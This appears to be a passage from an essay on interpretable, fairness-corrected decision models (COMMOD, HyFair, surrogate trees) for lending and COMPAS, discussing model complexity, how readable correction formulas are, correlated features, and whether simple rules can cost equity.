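| Model | COMPAS | Adult | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of depth 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
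| Tree of depth 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Neural network with 100 hidden units | 700 | 1,300 | 2,100 |
| Ordinary CART tree | 779 | 5,101 | 329 |
| Random forest | 59,126 | 273,861 | 17,956 |

By this count, a full surrogate tree of depth 9 has 1,023 nodes, which makes it more complex than the neural network for COMPAS. The count seems to overstate the complexity for an applicant, who needs only one path, but it seems reasonable for an auditor who has to read the whole tree.

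### Using a tree to guide the retraining

A tree can also help make a model fairer without describing the final model or making its decisions. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) look for people whose predicted score changes when only their protected attributes, such as race and sex, change. They are testing individual fairness, a different standard from parity between groups.

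Their program, HyFair, keeps a person's other features fixed, tries many combinations of protected attributes and counts how many clearly different scores the neural network gives. It then generates thousands of similar cases and fits a tree that separates the 5% with the highest counts from the rest. One rule for an Adult network covered people who, among other conditions, had certain types of employer and worked between 39 and 64 hours a week. HyFair tests each rule by sampling cases that don't meet its conditions, and keeps the rule only if those cases have clearly lower counts on average.

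Akash and colleagues used the rules to restrict the network's behaviour and the test cases to fine-tune it. The number of discriminatory cases on that network fell from 2,245 to about 770. The rules and the fine-tuning both contributed, so we can't tell from this figure alone how much the tree helped. The tree also describes the old network's problem, so the bank would still need to explain the new one.

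### A readable change to an unreadable model

COMMOD makes only the change readable. If the base model is a neural network, it stays opaque, and Rudin wanted developers to replace that kind of model. In their experiments, Di Gennaro and colleagues used logistic regression as the base model, which was already fairly readable.

The difference matters most to someone who loses a loan, like the earlier applicant whom the base model comfortably accepted and COMMOD refused. The bank can point to the features that make r negative, but r doesn't explain why the base model would have accepted this applicant. Advising the applicant on how to improve is even harder. While r stays negative, anything that raises the base logit lowers the corrected one, so a feature that normally helps may now count against the applicant. Nobody can say with confidence which features those are if the base model isn't interpretable.

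I think COMMOD's narrower explanation is defensible for model validation. Experts who have already tested and accepted the base model need to know what changed, and a complete account of both models might make the changes harder to see. But an applicant needs an explanation of the decision itself.

A bank can serve both kinds of reader by making both the base model and the correction readable. Soen and colleagues point out that a base tree of depth d and a correction tree of depth d′ can be written as a single tree of depth at most d + d′. A base tree of depth 4 and a correction tree of depth 3 would combine into a tree with at most 128 leaves. The bank would have to accept any accuracy it lost by simplifying the base model.

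### Tests without readers

To support their claim that COMMOD is readable, Di Gennaro and colleagues measure how few features its concepts use, how little the concepts overlap, and how well shallow trees can predict the flips. None of these tests involved people reading an explanation.

The first measurement has a technical weakness because it counts the weights above 0.01, while r depends on each concept's weights multiplied by the weight of the concept itself. If a developer divided all the weights within a concept by ten and multiplied the concept's own weight by ten, every r would stay the same, but the count could fall. In the COMPAS example, the contributions in the drug-charge concept are all far below 0.01, so that concept might look empty under this kind of count.

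Different concepts can also produce the same correction. In the earlier example, the bank could replace the two overlapping concepts with one for income and one for years in the job without changing r for anyone. The concepts may therefore not be the real reasons for a flip.

The third measurement is more informative because it depends on whose predictions were flipped, not on how the formula is written. If a tree of depth 2 predicts most of the flips, they are probably concentrated in a few easily described segments. But COMMOD's own explanation is a set of weights, so a bank that published the tree because it was easier to read would be back to using a post-hoc explanation.

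Jo and colleagues note that many ways of assessing interpretability involve asking people, especially practitioners and those affected. They didn't do this either, and instead rated for themselves how easily a person can follow each model. A useful experiment would give readers COMMOD's weights, a tree, or a linear FRAPPÉ correction together with the base scores, and ask them to predict which applicants' decisions change. Asking only whether an explanation seems clear wouldn't be enough, since people can find a wrong explanation clear.

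### Correlated features

Even a short linear formula can be misread when its features overlap. The age concept in the COMPAS example gives weight both to a defendant's age and to whether the defendant is over 45. The second feature can't change unless the defendant's age does, so neither weight makes much sense on its own.

Here are three invented corrections, where "over 45" is 1 for people older than 45 and 0 for everyone else.

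| Correction | r at age 40 | r at age 50 | Who is flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 − 0.02 × age − 0.8 × (over 45) | 0.6 | −0.4 | everyone over 45 |
| 0.6 − 1.0 × (over 45) | 0.6 | −0.4 | everyone over 45 |
| 4.6 − 0.1 × age | 0.6 | −0.4 | everyone over 46 |

The three flip the predictions for almost the same people, but someone comparing their weights would conclude that age in years matters a little in the first, not at all in the second and completely in the third.

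When two features carry nearly the same information, COMMOD's lasso penalty may keep one and set the other's weight to zero, and small chance variations in the data can determine which one it keeps. An auditor who sees a weight of zero for marital status might conclude that the correction ignores it, even though a feature such as relationship carries much of the same information.

Even with this problem, calculating r from all the features correctly identifies who was flipped, whereas an imperfect surrogate can get some cases wrong. But interpreting one weight at a time can be misleading. Trees have a similar problem, because two correlated features can be almost equally good choices for a split, and a few different cases in the training data may determine which one appears.

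So the bank would do better to describe the people whose decisions changed, including their ages, incomes and groups, than to publish only a list of weights. Di Gennaro and colleagues do some of this in the COMPAS example by reporting the share of decisions that changed in each concept's segment.

### Can simplicity itself cost equity?

A more basic objection comes from Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem that some more complex rule always improves on one based on cell averages. The theorem applies whether a developer fitted the cells to another model or built them in from the start.

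They also prove that this kind of simplification gives decision-makers a reason to use group membership against disadvantaged people. Suppose a college is choosing among applicants with good grades. In both groups, those who write a strong essay have a 90% chance of graduating, and the others have a 50% chance. But 60% of advantaged applicants write strong essays, compared with only 20% of disadvantaged applicants. If the college reads the essays, knowing an applicant's group doesn't improve its predictions. If it stops reading them, group membership becomes informative, because the average chance of graduating is 74% for advantaged applicants and 58% for disadvantaged ones. A college that wants the highest graduation rate then has a reason to prefer the advantaged group.

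The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the full score depends only on people's features, so two applicants with the same features are equally qualified whatever their group. The second is that the rule ranks people by average score. FairOCT may not do this, because its fairness limit can force it to give a leaf a less accurate prediction. COMMOD differs because it keeps the base model's detailed scores and adds a linear formula, which doesn't sort people into cells.

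The theorem therefore doesn't show that a readable, fairness-trained correction will be less fair than a surrogate, but it implies that a more complex rule could be better for everyone the bank cares about. Jo and colleagues cite a related result by Agarwal, that in general there are more complex models that do strictly better on both fairness and accuracy. In their experiments, complex models were more accurate at a given disparity, but the debiasing methods they tried seldom brought those models close to parity.

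The default tree that Soen and colleagues use also relies on group membership, but for a better purpose. It splits on the sensitive attribute first, which lets a small tree correct each group separately.
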